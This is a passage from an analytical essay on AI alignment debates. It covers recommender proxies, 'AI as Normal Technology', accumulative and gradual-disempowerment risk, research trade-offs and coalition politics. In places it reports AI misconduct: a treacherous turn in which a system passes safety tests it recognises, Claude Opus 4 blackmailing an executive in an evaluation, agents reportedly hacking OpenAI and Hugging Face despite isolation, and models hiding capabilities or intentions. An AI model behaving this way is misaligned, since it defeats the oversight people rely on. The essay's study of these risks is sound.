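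Most large platforms, including Facebook and Flipboard, therefore turned to human judgement. People labelled examples of clickbait, and engineers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that estimates whether a new item belongs to a category. A platform can use a classifier like this at three points:

- in training, by making less clickbait one of the recommender's objectives;
- before a launch, by favouring changes to the product that reduce clickbait;
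- when it serves recommendations, by removing or demoting particular items.

Platforms measure success by prevalence, the share of recommended items that the classifier identifies as clickbait. Stray and colleagues say that recommenders work better with these classifiers than with hand-designed metrics alone, though they do not say how much better. They attribute the difference to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

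Prevalence can also be misleading if a platform uses the same classifier to measure it and to remove items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are clickbait and the classifier catches 80 of them. Once the platform removes those 80, the classifier finds no clickbait, although 20 of the remaining 920 items, about 2%, still are clickbait. A fall from 10% to 2% would be a good result, but the platform would need people to label a fresh sample to find out about the remaining 2%.

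Clickbait was also a relatively easy problem, since few people defend it. Hateful and false content is harder to handle because people disagree politically about what counts as either, and classifiers for toxic language can misread posts in ways biased by race and gender.

The larger unsolved problem is that platforms fix one fault at a time, often after it has become widespread. Optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive, because the new proxy still omits something users value. Each fix takes months or years of research, labelling and training. Designers are also most likely to notice the problems that affect them and their friends.

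### Four directions for recommender alignment

To make this process less reactive, Stray and colleagues propose four directions, which draw partly on research about AI alignment.

Alignment work on present systems starts with better measures of alignment. Governments already assess well-being by combining people's reports of how they feel and what they did with statistics such as the unemployment rate, and a platform could track similar outcomes among its users. The difficulty is working out what caused any change. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, points out that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from those of what users choose to post, watch and share.

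Participatory design gives people a say in how the systems that affect them work. In one project, drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food delivery service each helped build a computer model of their own views about who should get a delivery. The system then combined the models' rankings using the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a model ranks it. Suppose three models rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with two points for first place and one for second. B wins with seven points to A's six, although more models rank A first, because none ranks B last. The researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that participants thought it was fairer.

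A food charity can identify nearly everyone with a stake in its decisions, but a platform with a billion users cannot. The people affected may include non-users, such as residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic.

Interactive value learning would let users tell a recommender what they want while they use it. A search query reveals a user's intention much more clearly than scrolling through an endless feed does. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests letting users tell a recommender about long-term goals, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends. Alignment researchers have also developed inverse reward design, in which a system treats the objective it was given as evidence of what its designers wanted rather than as a complete statement of it. A recommender that used this technique would treat clicks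 as one clue among several.

However, according to the 2022 synthesis, user controls that do nothing may still make users more satisfied, and users may not notice even large effects from controls that work. Some choices also harm the people who make them. If a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder that dieting videos would worsen, following her stated wish to see them may not be in her interests.

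An informed deliberative judgement is what a person thinks after having had time to reflect. Many people watch more television than they later think they should have. A platform could show users a summary of what they had seen over the past month, ask how well it matched their goals, and train the recommender on their answers as well as their clicks. But people may describe the tastes they wish they had instead of the ones they will act on, and those who answer may differ from those who do not.

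### Results on real platforms

Facebook tried a more ambitious proxy in 2017 and 2018, when it changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", hoping to improve well-being. It had published nothing about the outcome when Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021. Later that year, the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents in which staff warned that the change was rewarding angry and divisive posts. The goal was closer to what people value than clicks were, but Facebook still had to measure it with counts such as comments and reshares, which outrage also increases.

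*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) has since tested five alternative ranking algorithms without needing the platforms to change their own systems. Researchers used a browser extension to alter the posts that 9,386 people saw on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to one of the algorithms or to a control group.

The researchers report less political polarisation without a loss of engagement, but participants also reported more negative experiences on social media. They found no effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence. They conclude that "bridging" content, which appeals to people across a political divide, can improve some social outcomes without necessarily conflicting with the platforms' business model.

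The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not change what participants saw on their phones. The study also could not test how publishers would respond if a whole platform adopted one of these algorithms. Publishers had no reason to adapt their posts to a few thousand people's browsers, but they would have a strong reason to adapt to a platform-wide change, as they did when platforms rewarded clicks.

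Companies have at least discussed alternatives to ranking content by engagement. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer about a paper based largely on an eight-hour working session with representatives of seven major platforms. In *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that there are many better options than the simpler remedies some policymakers prefer, such as banning personalised feeds or promoting chronological ones. Stray and Arvind Narayanan both worked on that guide, although Narayanan is sceptical of alignment as a defence against catastrophic risk.

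### Widening what is aligned

In all of these cases, somebody still has to decide whose goals the recommender should serve. In his 2025 book on value alignment, the philosopher Travis LaCroix treats alignment as a structural problem between principals and agents, which present systems already pose. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task and an agent is whoever carries it out. Problems arise when the agent's objective differs from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. A homeowner can have the same trouble with a builder, so neither condition requires superintelligence.

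On this account, greater capability makes the problem more dangerous but does not create it. If that is right, critics who say alignment research presumes very powerful optimisers are describing a choice some researchers made, not a feature of the problem. A purely economic version of the account leaves out people who are affected by a system but delegate nothing to it. An employer delegates to a hiring tool, for example, but a rejected applicant does not, so she is not a principal. Anyone who wants alignment to protect her has to add a reason why her interests count.

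*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) widens the problem to include institutions. Like the standard of social judiciousness, it covers AI systems that do exactly what their operators intend and still produce bad results. In its main example, a user wants meaningful connection with friends. The recommender records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. People at each level respond sensibly to the metric they see, but none of these metrics shows whether the user has meaningful connection with friends. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time.

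They think this requires a better way to represent values, because the two usual ways lose too much:

- Preferences record what people choose but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family.
- Written principles are open to interpretation. A chatbot whose instructions tell it to be helpful could respond to a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam by giving them, by refusing, or by explaining the ideas.

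Their alternative is what they call thick models of value, which include some account of what makes something a value and how values support each other. In one such method, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, for example whether the words are kind or supportive. A preference survey would instead ask which option ChatGPT should recommend, and an open question might produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

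The method may find agreement that a survey would miss, but two people who both want a compassionate answer can still disagree about which answer is compassionate. A richer description of what users value also doesn't give a company a reason to act on it if the company earns more when users keep scrolling. Edelman and colleagues want to apply their approach to markets and democratic regulation as well as to AI assistants, and that might give companies a reason. But they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

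### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much more of the effort outside the AI system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control of them. Their argument does not depend on models being weak. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after GPT-5's release, and suggested that readers won over by a disappointing model might have misunderstood the thesis.

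"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow change because a new AI method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations learn to use it. Adoption is slower still in high-stakes work, where mistakes are harmful and hard to foresee. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

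The evidence on adoption is more mixed than the sepsis example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hiring, however, is a high-stakes use, and most large-scale screening of applicants began before courts had ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason to doubt that model alignment can prevent misuse, which is that the harm in a task often depends on context the model lacks. An attacker trying to steal an employee's password and a marketing department might both ask a model to write a friendly, persuasive email. A model that refused both would be less useful, and one that investigated every user to tell them apart would need access to a great deal of private data. They credit model alignment with reducing harmful and biased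 outputs, but they want the main defences against misuse to be further downstream, where an attack would do its damage.

Their general remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They give more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The table contrasts measures from the two essays with attempts to solve the same problems through the model.

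| Danger | Defence in the model | Defences around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Train it to refuse suspicious requests | Filter email, block malicious websites, train staff |
| Cyberattacks | Limit its ability to find flaws in software | Use AI to find and fix flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids; pay people who report flaws |
| Biological attacks | Remove dangerous knowledge | Screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials |
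| An agent that acts against its user's wishes | Train it to share the user's intentions | Give it as little access as possible, monitor it, stop it automatically, make its actions reversible |

Kasirzadeh similarly wants AI safety to borrow from older fields such as aviation and medicine. She suggests, for instance, that regulators learn from the system that monitors drugs for side effects after they go on sale.

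In their 2026 essay on the AI safety movement, also published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the movement that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They say AI amplifies existing risks, and they object to treating its effect on biological risk, for example, as an alignment problem. They are especially critical of the cybersecurity field, which they say does not routinely model catastrophic failures, even though the insurance market Lloyd's refuses to cover severe state-backed attacks. They think Amodei exaggerated somewhat when he said that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet, but they also think somebody should study the possibility.

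Their list of amplified risks also includes slow ones, such as the decline of journalism, which chatbots speed up by sending far fewer readers to news sites than traditional search engines do. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as entrenched discrimination, job losses and concentrated power matter much more than a takeover. They therefore propose much of what critics of long-range work ask for, without denying that AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

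They favour competition and openly released models because these prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, but they admit that both would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Systems that anticipate their overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would stop a paperclip maximiser. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

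Long-range researchers object that this process removes only the systems that misbehave where people can see them. A recommender has no information that a clickbait classifier exists, whereas a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass the tests. Experience with weaker systems would then give people confidence when they should have the least. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accordingly disputes that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it.

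A safety test could be almost useless if dangerous systems usually recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new systems are dangerous and that safe systems always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, a system that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it catches only 5% because dangerous systems usually recognise it, the chance is about 9.5%, barely below the original 10%.

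In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. They also rely on several layers of defence, some of which work without anyone knowing the system's goals. For example, requiring two employees to approve a large transfer protects a bank against a dishonest AI assistant much as it does against a dishonest clerk.

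The layers are a good answer for systems of roughly human ability. For systems well beyond that, the answer depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, and that people will be better able to predict it once they get there. A researcher concerned with the long term could accept their whole programme for that world and still want somebody to prepare for what comes after it. Methods for inspecting models are also unfinished, and Karnofsky was far from sure that they would be ready in time.

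They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. But those measurements could have shown that the asteroid would hit, so the comparison supports funding research on misalignment at least as much as it supports setting the risk aside.

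The incidents of summer 2026 pose problems for both sides. According to Texas Public Radio, OpenAI's agents hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face without alerting any humans. The agents were isolated, which is the kind of external control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the isolation failed. The harm also happened during testing, so customers' gradual learning to trust a product could not have prevented it. But Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so a downstream defence worked after the developer's had failed.

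### Whether there is time to build resilience

The AI Futures Project also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If the project is right, resilience may take too long to build. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, while hospitals may run the same software for many years.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered a version of this objection from the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. They expect jobs to change slowly because organisations adopt technology slowly, but attackers don't need to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how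 well society prepares.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of hacking as evidence. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than unaided humans at finding certain software flaws. Defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

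They also argue that the main alternative, restricting who can obtain powerful models, would delay access by only a few months, because openly available models are only that far behind the best. A single discovery that made training cheaper could end even that delay and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

This reply accounts for the speed of attackers better than for the slowness of governments. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the US federal government is not known for its competence at these things. If a hospital needs three years to replace its vulnerable software and attackers will have a dangerous model in six months, the hospital is exposed for two and a half years. Restrictions that delay the attackers by another six months would reduce this to two years, and a programme that halves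 the replacement time would reduce it to one. Doing both would still leave the hospital exposed for six months.

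## Can the same research serve both aims?

A hospital that replaces its vulnerable software is safer from today's criminals and from more capable AI systems that might attack it later. Several writers think much AI research could likewise reduce present harms while preparing for far more capable systems. Others say the two aims were never really separate, because ordinary harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. But Jha and colleagues argue that research that helps with one aim can set back the other.

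### Shared norms, methods and policies

Baum wants people to stop dividing AI researchers into presentists and futurists. He thinks a more important division is between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who want to build it for its own sake. Societalists of every kind could then cooperate on professional norms, technical research and policy.

If AI researchers normally cared about the social effects of their work, more of them would be available to deal with those effects. Baum expects such norms to last, so researchers who began with today's systems would move on to more advanced ones as they arrived. He recommends starting with near-term issues, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers find them easier to take seriously. Some of the people this attracts may then think harder about ethics and come to care about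 future generations. Critics of longtermism may dislike a plan that uses concern about discrimination partly to recruit longtermists. Baum also assumes that researchers who try to help society usually succeed, whereas Nielsen thinks much well-intended alignment research speeds up dangerous progress.

Baum gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of technical research that serves both aims. He cites an interview in which Amodei said that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both factions had praised it. Roytburg and Miller point to another overlap, between ethics research on making automated decisions transparent and safety research on how models work internally. Both deal with the difficulty of seeing why a model produced a given output, but they may need different explanations. A safety researcher looking for deception might want a map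 of the model's internal computations, which would be of little use to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what counted against her and how to appeal.

For policy, Baum's most concrete suggestion is to put more AI experts in government, through permanent jobs and fellowships such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An official who has learned to assess hiring software will know some of what it takes to assess a more dangerous system. He also mentions a proposal to word policies generally enough that they still apply when technology changes, for example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A rule that general gives a developer little idea of what to do.

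In 2019 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise called the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake, and asked for more attention to the connections between them. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the camps to cooperate without resolving the split. In their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people can agree on a practical decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Watermarks for synthetic media would fit this description, since the Stochastic Parrots authors backed the Future of Life Institute's proposal for them in 2023 while objecting to the focus on hypothetical risks in the institute's letter.

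Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call such agreements a stopgap, best suited to cases where action is urgent and the underlying dispute is far from resolved. Someone who thinks AI policy can wait therefore has little reason to accept one. Careless wording can also make an agreement useless. Both sides could sign a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but they would start arguing again as soon as a regulator had to apply it.

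In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) withheld some references, partly to protect individuals, because they considered the conflict sensitive. They think stereotypes exaggerate it, but they also identify a real disagreement over whether anyone will be able to build autonomous systems that people cannot control. They suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different departments. For example, one government office could test hiring software while another tests whether models evade human control. The offices would not need to agree on which danger was worse unless they had to share a budget.

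Bristow and colleagues also mention an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection, for outsiders who test AI systems. This may be the best of the practical proposals because it gives both groups something they need now. A researcher looking for racial bias and one looking for deception would both benefit if the developer could not sue them for testing its model.

### Could ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

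Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2023 interview that his concerns about AI were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this contrast overlooks one way an existential catastrophe could happen. The usual hypothesis, which she calls decisive, is that an extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster, as in the paperclip example. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This second hypothesis is neglected partly because of definitions like Toby Ord's, which treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event and so rules out a slow build-up of damage.

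Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals can break into the AI-connected devices in people's homes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then the following happens:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
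2. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse.
3. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Errors in AI systems that once seemed minor get worse in the crisis and spread to healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

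A calculation that is not from Kasirzadeh's paper shows how the earlier damage matters. Suppose society recovers from a blackout if the grid restarts quickly, or the banks keep paying people, or the public follows emergency instructions. If each of these has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail and society collapses in one blackout out of 1,000. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, this happens in one blackout out of eight. None of these changes looks existential by itself, but together they make collapse 125 times as likely. In Kasirzadeh's scenario the failures also make each other worse, which would increase the risk further.

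On this account, work on disinformation or insecure devices also reduces existential risk. Kasirzadeh therefore argues that research on how social harms combine deserves as much attention as research on superintelligence. She proposes that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For the decisive kind of risk, she would add central oversight of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation controls.

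*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different slow catastrophe, in which the economy could keep working but stop depending on people. It cites Critch and Russell (2023), who explain how competition could cause this. A company that automates its internal decisions can act faster than one whose managers approve each contract, and it can make deals faster still with other automated companies. Firms that keep people involved lose business, so more of them automate. Eventually the automated industries could get everything they need from each other and would have no economic reason to keep people alive. This could happen even if every manager made sensible decisions and no system planned a takeover.

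*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues extend this to culture and politics. AI-generated content would influence which ideas and customs spread. AI would also run an efficient state bureaucracy that no longer needed citizens' participation. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and people would find it increasingly hard to reverse the change because their labour, purchases and votes would matter less.

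These chains of events are also speculative. If each of the five steps in Kasirzadeh's scenario had an even chance of following from what came before, the probability of the whole sequence would be about 3%. She could answer that there are many other routes to collapse, just as people who fear a takeover could say there are many routes to one. She writes that there is no inherent reason to find her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but this isn't evidence for either. She leaves it to later research to simulate how the harms interact and work out how much damage society can absorb.

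Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also shows that a connected world can survive a severe shock.

Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but none that reduces it, and that they treat the public as largely passive. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did by breaking power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did by striking over AI. He also expects the results to differ between countries. The European Union's social protections, for instance, might absorb job losses better than American institutions would. Disempowerment that is both global and permanent therefore seems less likely to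 him.

The charge of passivity is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and whose scenario includes widespread protests. But those protests only deepen the crisis, and voters in the scenario never elect a government that changes course. Jedlička's history is only partly reassuring, since he notes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. He also thinks conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI might be among the most serious disruptions, even if the AI never arrives.

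The slow scenarios have one practical advantage over Bostrom's treacherous turn because people can watch their early stages. Statisticians can measure unemployment, trust in news and the frequency of cyberattacks every year, whereas a system that hides its aims might give no warning. Even good data would not show that these early stages lead to extinction.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right, her argument does not bring every present harm into research on existential risk, since she says that not all social risks have existential implications. A funder who ranked present harms by how much they contribute to a global collapse would probably put cyberattacks well above biased hiring. Loi and colleagues' argument from rights is a better defence of an applicant like Derek Mobley, because it does not depend on any risk to civilisation.

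### When one aim works against the other

Bristow and colleagues think the two camps overlap so much that progress for one is probably progress for the other. Jha and colleagues say they have found no published argument for claims like this. They accept that many projects help with more than one meaning of alignment, but think some require choosing between those meanings.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day and better training cuts the share containing a falsehood from 10% to 5%. People then receive 50,000 fewer false answers a day, which is clearly good for anyone worried about misinformation. But the model may also become more capable. If a plan has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model with a 10% chance of error per step completes the plan in 12% of attempts,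 and one with a 5% chance completes it in 36%. Someone who fears a takeover would care whose plan the model was carrying out, and might oppose the improvement unless the developer also added specific countermeasures.

This objection would apply to almost anything that makes AI more useful, so it can be decisive only if the aim is to stop progress altogether. More accurate models might also be easier to supervise, because people could rely more on the models' reports about their own work. Still, the example shows that reducing hallucination is not automatically a shared goal.

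Jha and colleagues describe several similar conflicts:

| Change to a model | What it might improve | What it might make worse |
|---|---|---|
| It understands its own situation better | It makes fewer mistakes through incompetence | It can recognise a safety test and hide what it can do |
| It contradicts users' false beliefs more often | Fewer users end up isolated in their own version of the facts | Its developer gains more influence over what people believe |
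| Its written reasoning contains nothing offensive or alarming | Users find it more acceptable | It may learn to conceal its intentions |

People who agree that gradual disempowerment is a danger can still disagree about whether chatbots should contradict users, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that this concern will unite the field. A chatbot that flatters its users could encourage their delusions, and Jha and colleagues note that correcting this might reduce the risk of disempowerment. But people worried about the same risk could object to giving a few companies the power to overrule what millions of users believe.

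Jha and colleagues ask how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, but they do not claim to have measured this trade-off. They also ask whether a model that better understands its situation is more able to underperform deliberately on safety tests. To answer the first question, researchers could give a model the same deception tests before and after training it to avoid falsehoods, much as Wang and colleagues compared hiring decisions. They would also have to rule out other changes to the model as the cause of any difference.

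Some existing results concern related trade-offs. The training that Wang and colleagues studied improved task reliability but somewhat reduced social judiciousness. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it said the scenario was a test, so a model that was better at recognising tests might look safer than it was. Jha and colleagues also note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test. Newer reasoning models can therefore be less truthful in some respects, and the link between competence and accuracy may be weaker than the earlier hallucination example suggests.

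Jha and colleagues agree that filtering training data could serve both aims without much reducing a model's useful abilities. A developer could, for instance, remove racist material and instructions for making weapons in the same process. They also think both sides could benefit from outside evaluation, but warn that a regulator has to specify what the evaluators should look for. Otherwise an auditor might check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the people affected wanted to know whether it discriminated, or the other way round. The EU AI Act mentions alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate evaluation methods, but according to Jha and colleagues its discussion of audits does not distinguish between the different meanings of alignment.

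For this reason, they call Roytburg and Miller's proposals to unify safety and ethics research premature. Evidence that the two groups rarely write papers together cannot show whether their aims are compatible. Jha and colleagues propose that major conferences set up separate submission tracks and groups of reviewers for different kinds of alignment, so that people with the relevant expertise judge each paper. That might improve the reviews, but it could also give researchers even less reason to read each other's work.

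### The dispute over political alliances

People who disagree about research might still want to pressure the same companies. Transformer describes an argument about this within the AI safety movement in spring 2026. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the political left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the movement needs allies because it cannot match the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March had drawn a couple of hundred people at most.

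McCoy expects much larger crowds to turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these issues arise because investors and executives have great power and answer to nobody, which is also why people worry about extinction. On this view, someone who campaigns against biased hiring software and someone who fears an AI takeover can work together if they agree that AI developers should be accountable to the public, even if they disagree about what AI will become.

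The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such an "omnicause" would eventually drop existential risk. He doubts that demands that attract crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, necessarily make good policy. He thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulating AI, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. The Center for AI Safety has already had some trouble like this. It parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language, and he still argues for a broad coalition.

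Both sides can cite a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy can argue that such an unpopular cause will make no progress without allies, while Leicht can respond that those allies will have little reason to defend it once politicians start negotiating.

A joint campaign could also make each cause harder to understand. A politician who has heard mainly about lost jobs might support retraining but see no reason for an international agreement to stop building more capable systems. Similarly, if campaigners against discrimination presented biased hiring as a step towards human extinction, anyone who doubted the extinction claim might also dismiss the bias, although the evidence for bias is much better.

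Suppose the two groups supported a bill that let rejected job applicants appeal to a person and required companies to get a licence before training very powerful models. The right of appeal would not slow down any laboratory, and the licence would not affect hiring software already on sale. Legislators could therefore win over half of the coalition by keeping one provision and dropping the other. Supporters of legal protection for independent testers would be harder to divide, because the same clause would protect testers who look for bias and those who look for deception.
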